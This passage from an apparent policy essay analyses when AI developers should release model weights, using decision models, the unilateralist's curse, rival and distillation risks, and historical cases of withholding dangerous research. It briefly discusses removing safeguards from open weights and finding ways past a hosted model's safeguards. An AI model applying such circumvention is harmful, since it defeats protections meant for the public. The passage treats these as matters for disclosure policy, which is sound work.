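| Whether the defences are adequate | 5 | 9 | 13.4 |
| The same, with a 50% chance of finding out | 5 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 8 |

Hosting first is the best option in every row, even when it yields no new information, because people benefit from the model in the meantime. This result depends on the hosted version being harmless, and real safeguards sometimes fail. Hosting would also be worse than immediate release in the bottom row if its benefit were less than 2.5 per period, which might be true of a model whose main users need the weights.

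Koh and Sanguanmoo give a more general argument for moving in steps. They imagine a regulator who limits how fast a firm can scale up an irreversible technology and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success. They prove that such a limit gives the best guaranteed result for society, whatever the firm knows privately. The main reason is that if a firm with these incentives goes slower than the limit, it has probably learned something worrying, so its caution also benefits society.

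In their model, the technology can grow in small steps. Hosted access can also grow this way, from a hundred users to a million. Expanding access in stages gives the developer better evidence for deciding whether to publish the weights, but publishing them is still a single large step.

If a developer hosts a model for a year and sees little misuse, that is only weak evidence of how people would use a published copy. Someone planning a serious crime may avoid a monitored service, and users of a hosted model usually can't remove its safeguards as thoroughly as they could with the weights. The developer would also need to test modified versions, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

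A stage also has to allow for a real decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies adopting AI, notes that a sequence of steps is an option only if the company has a credible right to continue, a limited loss if it stops, and a meaningful choice later. If a developer will publish the weights in March whatever the hosted trial shows, the trial adds no quasi-option value, though it may still give others time to prepare.

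Early access for defenders, as in Project Glasswing, gives them time to put protections in place before wider release. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a contest over software flaws in *The Oracle's Gambit* and find that defenders do better if they receive a new model first than if both sides get it at once. But Commey shows that a long head start can still be nearly useless. If defenders need two years on average to put protections in place, and capable attackers need three months to get an equivalent model elsewhere, a one-year head start succeeds only about 11% of the time, and a longer one would barely help.

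### When to wait and when to stop

In the worked example, releasing now carries a 10% chance of a net loss of 140 in the second period (a harm of 150 minus that period's benefit of 10), which is an expected loss of 14. Waiting avoids this loss only if it reveals the problem, so the expected loss avoided is 14 multiplied by the chance that it does. Delay is worthwhile if the result is larger than 10, the benefit the developer gives up by waiting.

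Irreversibility justifies a delay only if several conditions hold. The developer must be unsure whether the release would do more harm than good, and the delay must have a good chance of producing evidence that would change its decision. The release must still be possible and useful later. The developer also needs some confidence that a rival won't publish an equivalent model in the meantime, since that would remove much of the benefit of waiting. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can also help if the action will become more beneficial over time. A release could become more beneficial if hospitals repaired their software or a government stockpiled protective equipment during the delay.

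The stricter condition in *Responsibility follows control* is that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. This standard is sensible for a ban with no end date but too demanding for a short delay to find out whether the release is dangerous. A 10% chance that defences are inadequate is not clear evidence of danger, yet in the example it makes waiting the better choice.

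Each further delay needs its own justification, which becomes harder to provide as the developer learns more. Suppose that during the first wait the developer runs a test that would detect inadequate defences 80% of the time, and the defences pass. The chance that they are inadequate falls from 10% to about 2%. Even a perfect second test could then avoid an expected loss of only about 3, while delaying for it would mean giving up another 10 in benefits. The developer should release, although it still can't be certain that the defences will hold.

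Irreversibility alone therefore never justifies permanent refusal. Waiting is valuable because it lets a developer choose later, and a developer that would refuse whatever it learned has given up that choice. In the example, its policy is worth 0, less than releasing at once. Sunstein warned in 2002 that trying to be cautious about every risk "will be paralyzing", because it rules out doing nothing as well as acting.

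A developer may still be right never to publish a particular model, but it needs a different reason, which is that the expected harm still exceeds the benefit. In the second period of the example, release is worthwhile only if the chance of inadequate defences is below 1 in 15. If tests show that the model can help a novice make a pathogen, and there is no vaccine, that chance may stay above 1 in 15 for many years. The developer should then keep withholding the model, but reconsider if someone develops a vaccine.

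## When one developer among many can release

The argument for waiting assumed that one developer controlled whether a model was released. But several companies can train comparable models, and any of them can post its weights without the others' consent. This casts doubt on the argument's last premise, that others will not soon release the same thing anyway. Some people conclude that each developer should be more cautious than it would be alone, and others that caution is pointless.

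### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine a group of people who can each take a step that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each makes a separate, imperfect estimate of whether the step would do good. If it would do harm, one person who overestimates its value is enough to cause that harm. The group acts too often because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

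If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of judging a harmful release to be safe, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 developers who each judge correctly 95% of the time, that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Excessive caution does not accumulate across developers in the same way. If the release would do good, a few developers wrongly holding back has little effect, because another will publish.

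In 1859 a wealthy Australian grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, which multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many others could have imported rabbits earlier. When many people can each act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is likely to act, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder for reversible actions, since people can undo a mistake, though with some loss. If one company is too optimistic about a dangerous model and posts its weights, no one can recall them.

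None of this requires bad motives. Real developers also profit from releases, which gives them another reason to publish too much. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) add that a general bias towards optimism would raise the risk further.

### Judgements that err together

The 64% figure assumes that developers make mistakes independently. They probably don't, since they run similar tests and read the same research. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) gives an example with two judgements, each wrong 20% of the time. At least one is wrong 36% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 20% of the time if they always occur together. If the 20 developers' errors always coincided, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 64% to 5%.

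Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a formula for the cases in between. They also measured how often 28 language models made the same mistakes on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Errors by open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. With that correlation, the formula gives a 29% chance that at least one of the 20 developers wrongly releases. The 0.6 figure is only a stand-in because it was measured on language models, not companies, but it suggests the curse could be much weaker than the simple calculation implies and still be serious.

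Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. Twenty developers who reach the same conclusion independently are very likely to be right, but if they all relied on one flawed test, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one developer's conclusion.

### Remedies and their costs

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should act alone less often than their own judgement suggests. They could first share their evidence and reasoning. But discussion does not always produce agreement, and if they are deciding whether to publish a dangerous method, sharing the evidence may itself cause the harm.

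A developer that cannot consult the others can still correct its own estimate of a release's value by asking what the release would be worth if everyone else thought it a bad idea. A sensible bidder at an auction makes a similar correction for the chance that the winner has overpaid. In one example, both the true values and the errors in estimating them have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

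Developers could also let a group or institution decide, whatever they privately believe. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a majority vote. If the 20 developers err independently, the chance that more than half wrongly approve a harmful release is less than one in a billion, but it is still 5% if they always err together. It is also unclear who should vote, because a vote among companies able to release a model would exclude people who had decided that such models were too dangerous to build, as well as most of the people the release would affect.

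Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If a release would do good, and each of 20 developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 64% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, so their argument does not support always deferring to the most cautious developer.

A majority can also be wrong to restrain a dissenter. The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites people such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that societies already discourage independent action too much. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, though people may remember its successes better than its failures. But Schindler and Tubman opposed people with very different goals, whereas the curse concerns people who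 share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. The post also accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution.

Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that existing institutions often limit the damage from optimistic judgements. A researcher can send a promising malaria drug to the next stage despite signs of side effects, because later tests can catch them. This is a good reason to tolerate optimism early in a process that somebody can still stop, but not when a developer is about to post a model's weights. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories.

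Coordination can also strengthen groups that are already too powerful. The 2013 paper gives the example of a criminal cartel that survives because none of its bosses breaks away. If the leading AI companies agreed to keep their weights private, they would also protect themselves from cheaper competitors, so outsiders would have reason to doubt that safety was the only motive.

### If a rival will release anyway

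The argument against restraint is that if a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, a developer that holds back gives up benefits and only delays the release of such a model. This possibility can be added to the two-period example from the discussion of waiting, in which releasing now was worth 5 and waiting to learn whether society's defences were adequate was worth 9.

Suppose that with probability *q* a rival releases an equivalent model at the start of the second period, with the same benefit and the same risk. If it does, the second period is worth 10 − 15 = −5, whatever the developer has learned. Releasing now is still worth 5, because a second, equivalent model adds nothing. Waiting is worth 9(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 9 − 14*q*, so it is better than releasing now only if *q* is below about 0.29.

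Hosting the model first is worth 13.4 without a rival and 4 − 5 = −1 if the rival releases, so its value is 13.4 − 14.4*q*. This is better than immediate release until *q* reaches about 0.58.

| Chance that a rival releases | Release now | Withhold, then decide | Host, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 9 | 13.4 |
| 25% | 5 | 5.5 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 75% | 5 | −1.5 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 5 | −5 | −1 |

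The number of rivals matters a great deal because any one of them can release. To keep *q* below 0.29 with three independent rivals, each must have less than about an 11% chance of releasing. With 19, the limit falls to about 1.8% each.

Delay alone can also be valuable. Suppose defenders use the extra time to cut the chance that their defences are inadequate from 10% to 5%. Waiting is then worth 9.5 if no rival releases and 2.5 if one does, so withholding the model is better than releasing it immediately until *q* reaches about 0.64. The argument that someone else will release is strongest when nobody would use the delay to prepare.

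A developer has to estimate both whether and when a rival will release. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) finds that a firm has less reason to publish its weights the further it is ahead of existing open models, so the rival most likely to release is a company that is catching up. If open models trail by four to seven months, as the UK AI Security Institute found for cyberattacks in July 2026, a leading developer probably has time for three months of testing before anyone publishes an equivalent model, but not for two years.

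### Whose access withholding delays

A withheld model may reach some people much later than others. Commey's July 2026 model of release policies therefore measures the delay separately for different groups. Skilled adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute. Defenders also look for one, but many lack the money or contacts to get it. Opportunists mostly misuse whatever is easy to get.

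Commey assumes that skilled adversaries and defenders each have a constant rate *λ* of finding an adequate substitute. The chance that a group has found one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*λt*). The starting values are 0.95 a year for skilled adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. Releasing the model would raise both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, withholding it hurts defenders more than adversaries.

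The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. If adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, a release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' expected capability as to the defenders'. Opportunists gain almost the whole capability from a release, because they would rarely find a substitute.

Early access also does little good if the defenders who get it look after only a few of the systems at risk. Commey represents their coverage with a number called reach. It rises when more maintainers take part and when they protect different software in different countries. The model compares four policies:

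| Policy | Defenders' reach | Welfare with starting values | Share of 2,048 cases in which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted or restricted access | 0.18 | −1.46 | 18% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | 0.48, then 1 | −1.07 | 31% |
| Open weights with safeguards | 1 | −1.11 | 44% |
| Open weights with few safeguards | 1 | −1.96 | 7% |

With the starting values, the best plan gives selected defenders about 1.7 years of early access. They would have roughly a 72% chance of putting protection in place before skilled adversaries found a substitute. Landolt and colleagues also favour a head start for defenders, but in their model attackers stay a generation behind until the public release, whereas in Commey's they can find a substitute at any time.

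Open weights with safeguards do well even though skilled adversaries can remove them, because Commey assumes that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. Hosting is the best policy in 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% of those with the most. As skilled adversaries get faster, the share of cases in which hosting is best falls from 25% to 13%. The argument that someone else will release anyway applies mainly to adversaries who would look for the other developer's model. If they already have it, withholding can be worthwhile only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the help it denies to defenders.

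The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how fast the different groups find substitutes. Hosting is best in 8% of cases under a narrower range of assumptions and in 32% under a wider range. The groups in the model also find substitutes independently, which leaves out the possibility of a single leak supplying everyone at once.

The model can't show how much irreversibility should count either, because the size of the penalty for permanence is one of Commey's assumptions. It also discounts the future at 35% a year, so a harm ten years away counts for only about 3% as much as the same harm today, even though copies of the weights may still be in use then. A high enough penalty for permanence could make up for this.

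### Leaks, theft and imitation

People can get a substitute even if no developer chooses to release one. Weights can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did within a week, or someone can steal them. A thief may keep the weights private, so theft doesn't always have the same effect as publication. A developer that published a model because a foreign government might steal it would give everyone access to weights that might otherwise have stayed private or reached only that government.

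A company can imitate a hosted model without its weights by training its own model on the hosted model's answers (distillation). According to a September 2026 advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, distillation has considerably shortened development for Chinese AI companies and reduced its cost. Stout (2026) reports in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

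*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. If he is right, imitation can be very fast, since Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 came out. But *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the published figures do not measure how much China's wider AI sector depends on distillation.

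In Commey's model, the rates at which a substitute could arise by separate routes add up. If rivals would develop one independently at a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of a substitute within a year is 39%. Adding imitation at a rate of 0.3 and theft at 0.05 raises the chance to 57%. If the developer prevented all imitation, it would fall to 42%. Stout argues that providers are best placed to detect large-scale copying because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of questions. A developer can therefore make its own restraint more effective by guarding its hosted model, but this can't prevent independent development.

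### When coordination helps

A developer can usefully hold back a release on its own if it has a long lead over its rivals, or if defenders will use the time before a rival publishes. Coordination helps when several developers would each hold back if they expected the others to.

Suppose two developers have equivalent models, and each thinks there is a 75% chance that the other will publish next period. In the two-period example, hosting first is worth only 2.6 and publishing now is worth 5, so both publish now. Hosting first would be worth 13.4 if each could be sure that the other would not publish before learning whether the defences were adequate, but neither can secure that assurance just by holding back its own model.

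In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety work advances at a fixed pace. If either firm gets too far ahead of that work, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms race when the risk is low, and self-interest is enough to slow them down when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An agreement could help most in this middle range by changing those expectations, though it would be harder to keep if the firms could hide their progress.

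In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a future race can help persuade a firm to stay slow today. Restraint over open weights is harder to sustain. Much of the harm from a release may fall on strangers, so developers have less self-interest in holding back. They could threaten to punish a company that published its weights, but carrying out the threat would not bring the weights back, so an agreement has to prevent the first breach.

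An agreement to accept the majority's decision also has to include nearly every developer that could release. Suppose 15 of 20 developers join and the other five act alone, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing. The chance that at least one of the five publishes a harmful model is about 23%. That is much lower than the 64% chance if all 20 act alone, but still very high if the harm would be catastrophic. Each additional capable developer that refuses to join raises the chance further, so an agreement is likely to work best while only a few companies can train such a model.

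## Publishing dangerous methods and findings

A scientist who discovers a dangerous method is in much the same position as a developer with a dangerous model. The scientist cannot take the method back after publishing it, and another laboratory may publish it even if the scientist does not. But a scientist can announce the result and leave out the details needed to repeat it, whereas half of a model's weights would be useless. Scientists have tried withholding details several times, with mixed results.

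### Data, ideas and news

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguished several kinds of information hazard, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. It may also be a general idea, such as using nuclear fission in a bomb, from which a capable reader can work out the details. Bostrom counts the mere news that something works as a kind of idea, but it deserves separate treatment because it is even harder to withhold.

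A laboratory can withhold data by guarding a file whose contents outsiders are unlikely to guess. Ideas are harder to withhold, because an idea can be stated in a sentence and another scientist may have the same one. News that something works can get out without anyone announcing it, as when the US government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* in effect confirmed the magazine's hydrogen bomb design.

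News that a project has succeeded can lead others to attempt it, even if the news contains no details. Suppose a laboratory thinks a project has a 10% chance of being possible, would cost $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked. The expected return is $5 million, less than the cost, so the laboratory doesn't start. If it hears that somebody else has succeeded, the expected return rises to nearly $50 million.

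Bostrom adds that drawing attention to public information can be dangerous too. There are countless ways to do harm, and a warning about the worst of them narrows an enemy's search. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, give two examples. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they must think such weapons useful and began its own programme. Al-Qaeda started a biological weapons programme because Americans seemed so worried about bioterrorism.

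### The fission papers

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible. In January 1939, in New York, he learned that other scientists had discovered uranium fission. A chain reaction would be possible if each atom that split released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their measurements of these neutrons to themselves. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

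By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission released about two neutrons per atom. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to hold the results back if the majority wanted to. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had just published that fission released neutrons, though not how many, so Szilard's friends cabled to propose a joint delay. Under the proposal, journals would receive papers as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but would not print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies.

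Two leading British physicists promised support, but Joliot refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, attributes his refusal to a letter that an American journal had received before everyone joined the pact. Weart found other reasons. The French doubted that everybody would keep an unprecedented agreement which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also feared losing credit and funding, and thought private copies would reach Germany anyway. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per atom, which prompted scientists in both Germany and Britain to alert their governments.

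In 1940 secrecy worked better. Fermi and a student had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that carbon would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but Columbia's George Pegram persuaded him to keep the figure secret. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and chose a much rarer material, which they never got enough of. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before publishing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and credit to the authors.

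This is the strongest case for withholding. Secrecy may have gained years, though Weart says only that publishing the carbon figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. The secret also had to last only until the war ended, and publication would have done little to help defenders because there was no good defence against a nuclear bomb.

Even so, the physicists did not manage to withhold everything. Newspapers had been discussing fission weapons since early 1939. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper on what later turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb, but three weeks later two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route because they had not noticed its connection with weapons.

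### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams wrote papers showing that H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, could change to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted to *Nature*. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) what the journals should do. The board had no legal power over the journals, as Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously in December 2011 that the journals should publish only if the authors removed the information needed to repeat the experiments.

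But public health researchers would have needed those details, and nobody had a way to share them with those researchers alone. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for this and that no agency was willing to take the job on. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) called for full publication. At the end of March, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed itself, voting unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's.

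In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research soon and might improve bird flu monitoring. They also thought withholding the papers could damage international cooperation against pandemics. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the work. They also doubted the benefits would come soon, because existing monitoring was too weak to catch such a virus before it spread.

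*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, so the recommendation gained about five months. It probably couldn't have gained much more, since Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The researchers themselves gained more time by pausing this kind of experiment in January 2012. Epstein reports that they planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year.

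Scientists still disagree about how defenders benefited from the research. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, argued that the promised benefits had yet to appear. Four years later, *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* described one real benefit, which was that people monitoring wild viruses now had warning signs to look for. Those signs help only if someone is looking for them and can act on them in time, which the six dissenters had doubted.

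### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013 scientists at the California Department of Public Health announced what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sick baby. Available antitoxins did not appear to stop it. Stephen Arnon, who led the work, persuaded the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to print the papers without the toxin's genetic sequence. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom the editors consulted, called the decision "responsible and prudent" in NPR's *Why scientists held back details on a unique botulinum toxin* (2014).

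The department had told the media that federal agencies wanted the sequence withheld. It later admitted that this was wrong, and Korch's *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (2014) confirmed that the government had made no such recommendation. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reported that officials had instead been asking for the bacterium to test treatments against it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014.

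Once other laboratories had the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked after all. The infectious-disease news service CIDRAP quoted a CDC scientist's guess that the California researchers had tested an older, weaker antitoxin. Government scientists published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the announcement, because early results had suggested that the toxin was treatable.

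The sequence was kept secret until researchers knew they had a defence, but the defence had existed all along, so the secrecy was unnecessary. Keeping the bacterium and its sequence from other laboratories delayed the discovery of this. Waiting is valuable if it brings information, but here the people best placed to provide it were among those kept out. The secret was also hard to keep, because any laboratory with the bacterium could work out the sequence again, and Arnon worried that anyone could request it under California's public records law.

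Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, praised the Californians' sense of responsibility but thought they could have shared the sequence confidentially with other researchers. He suggested giving such data to a neutral third party, or setting an end date for the secrecy.

### The horsepox paper

Scientists at the University of Alberta, led by David Evans, used synthetic DNA to recreate horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Horsepox does not infect people, but smallpox killed about 300 million in the 20th century before a worldwide campaign eradicated it. Only two laboratories officially hold the smallpox virus, and some people feared that the team's paper would help somebody make the virus without a sample from either one.

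Defense One's *It’s Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) reported that two leading journals had rejected the horsepox synthesis paper, and predicted that another would accept it. *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018. Its review committee unanimously decided that the benefits outweighed the risks because the work used known methods and might lead to better vaccines. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) called the claim about known methods misleading and the research "all risk and no reward".

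Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, points out that a paper can be published even if many journals reject it, because only one has to accept it. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with journals in place of developers. Inglesby therefore wants the main review to happen before anyone does the experiment.

Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, replied that talented scientists did not need their paper as a blueprint, and that the work still took advanced training and rare facilities. Four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the paper at the authors' request. Noyce and Evans also wrote that all attempts to oppose technological advances had failed over the centuries. Even if that is true, a delay may still be worth a lot, as Fermi's carbon figure suggests.

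The rejections delayed the details by some months, but the press had covered the news well before the paper appeared. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, notes that journalists spelled out what the work implied and so spread the hazard efficiently. The details probably could not have stayed secret for decades anyway, because making DNA keeps getting cheaper.

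Defenders seem to have gained little. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz (2018) found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. The United States was already stockpiling a smallpox vaccine safer than the old one. The CDC also said it would have shared its sample of horsepox, in which case nobody had to make the virus to study it as a vaccine. The researchers did show that guarding two laboratories is not enough to keep smallpox out of reach. Inglesby objects that the same argument would justify creating almost any danger to prove that it exists.

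### Why software is a special case

People who find flaws in software have a working rule for this problem, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker writes a patch, and the finder publishes the details once the patch is ready. Finders often set a deadline for publication so that a company can't avoid fixing a flaw by keeping it secret forever.

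A hypothetical example shows why the rule works. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each week of finding a flaw on their own, and the maker needs eight weeks to repair it. If the finder publishes at once, attackers can use the flaw for eight weeks. If the finder waits for the repair, the chance that attackers discover the flaw first is only about 8%. If the finder tells nobody and the flaw stays open, that chance reaches 41% within a year. But if no repair is possible, waiting eight weeks to publish only delays the attackers' permanent advantage by eight weeks.

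Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers took their ideas about openness from computer security without checking whether this condition held. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, and attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. Fixes can be harder in other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. There was no simple and fully effective remedy except to replace the lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Some viruses have no vaccine. In the 1960s, a paper on enriching uranium would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping either country protect itself.

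Many uses of AI exploit people's habits, which are also hard to patch. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. A company can warn its staff about this, but people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

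A publication also helps readers of intermediate skill most, because the least capable can't use it and the most capable could have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". This weakens one defence of the horsepox paper. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018, *Erratum for DiEuliis and Gronvall*) thought the paper might give extra instruction only to experienced people, but they are the people who could use it.

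Software may now be less of a special case than it was in 2020, because a patch can reveal the flaw to attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Coordinated disclosure therefore has to cover the patch as well as the flaw.

### Methods, weaknesses and data in AI

OpenAI borrowed a term from computer security in 2019, when it withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding was futile. One of them complained that OpenAI was waiting several months, when people who find software flaws often wait only about one. But they wait that month so that someone can write a patch, and no patch could fix readers' willingness to believe plausible text.

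When a method makes models more capable, there is no maker to warn and no flaw to fix, but researchers can still choose how much of the method to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a scientific insight helps highly skilled teams that were close to finding it themselves, while code helps less skilled ones. Trained weights help people who can't afford the training. Publishing a paper without code therefore keeps the method from some potential users, at least until someone else writes the code.

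The usual excuse for publishing everything is that another team will soon do so. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set that argument aside and ask what they would want the whole field to do. That would stop small additions from building up unnoticed, as they can with model releases. But a team that holds back alone may achieve nothing and lose the credit. Szilard saw this problem in 1939 and suggested paying young physicists for papers they didn't publish.

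Weaknesses in a hosted model are more like software flaws, because the developer can fix them. A researcher who finds a new way past Fable 5's safeguards can report it to Anthropic privately and publish after Anthropic fixes the weakness. With open weights, this works only before release, since a published method for removing the safeguards will keep working on every copy already released. There is still a reason to publish some of these findings. If researchers had not disclosed that supposedly tamper-resistant safeguards were easy to undo, developers might have relied on them when deciding what to release.

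Filtering dangerous biological data out of a model's training data does little to stop people who already have the data, since they can cheaply train the model on it. Filtering helps most with data that nobody has posted yet, which a laboratory could keep on a controlled server and show only to approved researchers. A developer would also have to keep its list of filtered material private, which would make it somewhat less transparent.

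The NSABB had no controlled access of this kind in 2012, when it called for a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who needed them. American policymakers have since put more effort into deciding which experiments to fund. In 2013 the health department issued a funding framework for some bird flu research. One condition was that the researchers expected to share the results widely, so a project whose results would have to stay secret should not have been funded. Epstein reports that the broader government policy of May 2024 still applied only to research with government funding. A policy like that would not have covered the horsepox work, which an American drug company paid for, and would not cover most of what AI companies do.

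### What secrecy costs

Secret results can contain mistakes that outsiders cannot correct. Secrecy in 1940 left German physicists with a wrong figure for how much carbon absorbs neutrons, but it also misled French and British scientists. The French scientists who escaped to England had committed themselves to heavy water, as the Germans had, and the British followed them and thought carbon an unlikely choice. In California, a possible weakness in one laboratory's test became a national worry because other laboratories could not repeat the test.

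Scientists also waste effort on rediscovering things. Keim complained that other scientists had to work out the botulinum sequence again before the wider field could use it. A second discovery can also be dangerous. In 2001 Australian researchers published their finding that an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government thought publication safer largely because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics replied that potential attackers could also learn from the paper how a vaccine might fail.

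Whoever holds a secret decides who else may work on it. Arnon turned down requests from botulinum researchers in Germany and Wisconsin, and Keim wrote that it is unethical to hold back competitors for personal or commercial reasons when public health is at stake. Outsiders have no way to tell whether a refusal like Arnon's comes from caution or self-interest. An AI company that keeps a training method secret for safety also keeps it from its rivals. Shevlane and Dafoe add that open research lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which they need to know to hold the laboratories to account.

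Most of these problems get worse the longer a result is kept secret, and ease as more qualified people are given access to it. Keim proposed that a neutral party hold the result until a set date, which would deal with many of them when a defence is on the way. An end date would not help with a method for making a virus that has no vaccine, because publishing it in five years would be as irreversible as publishing it today. Lewis and colleagues suggest thinking about such results before doing the work, when a laboratory can still choose a different experiment and has nothing to keep secret.

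## Release rules that developers set for open weights

Scientists have mostly argued about dangerous papers after doing the experiments, when they already wanted to publish. An AI developer can decide what evidence it will require for posting any weights before it has a particular model to sell. The Chinese company DeepSeek published rules of this kind on 3 December 2026, in a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) had compared eight companies and listed risk frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

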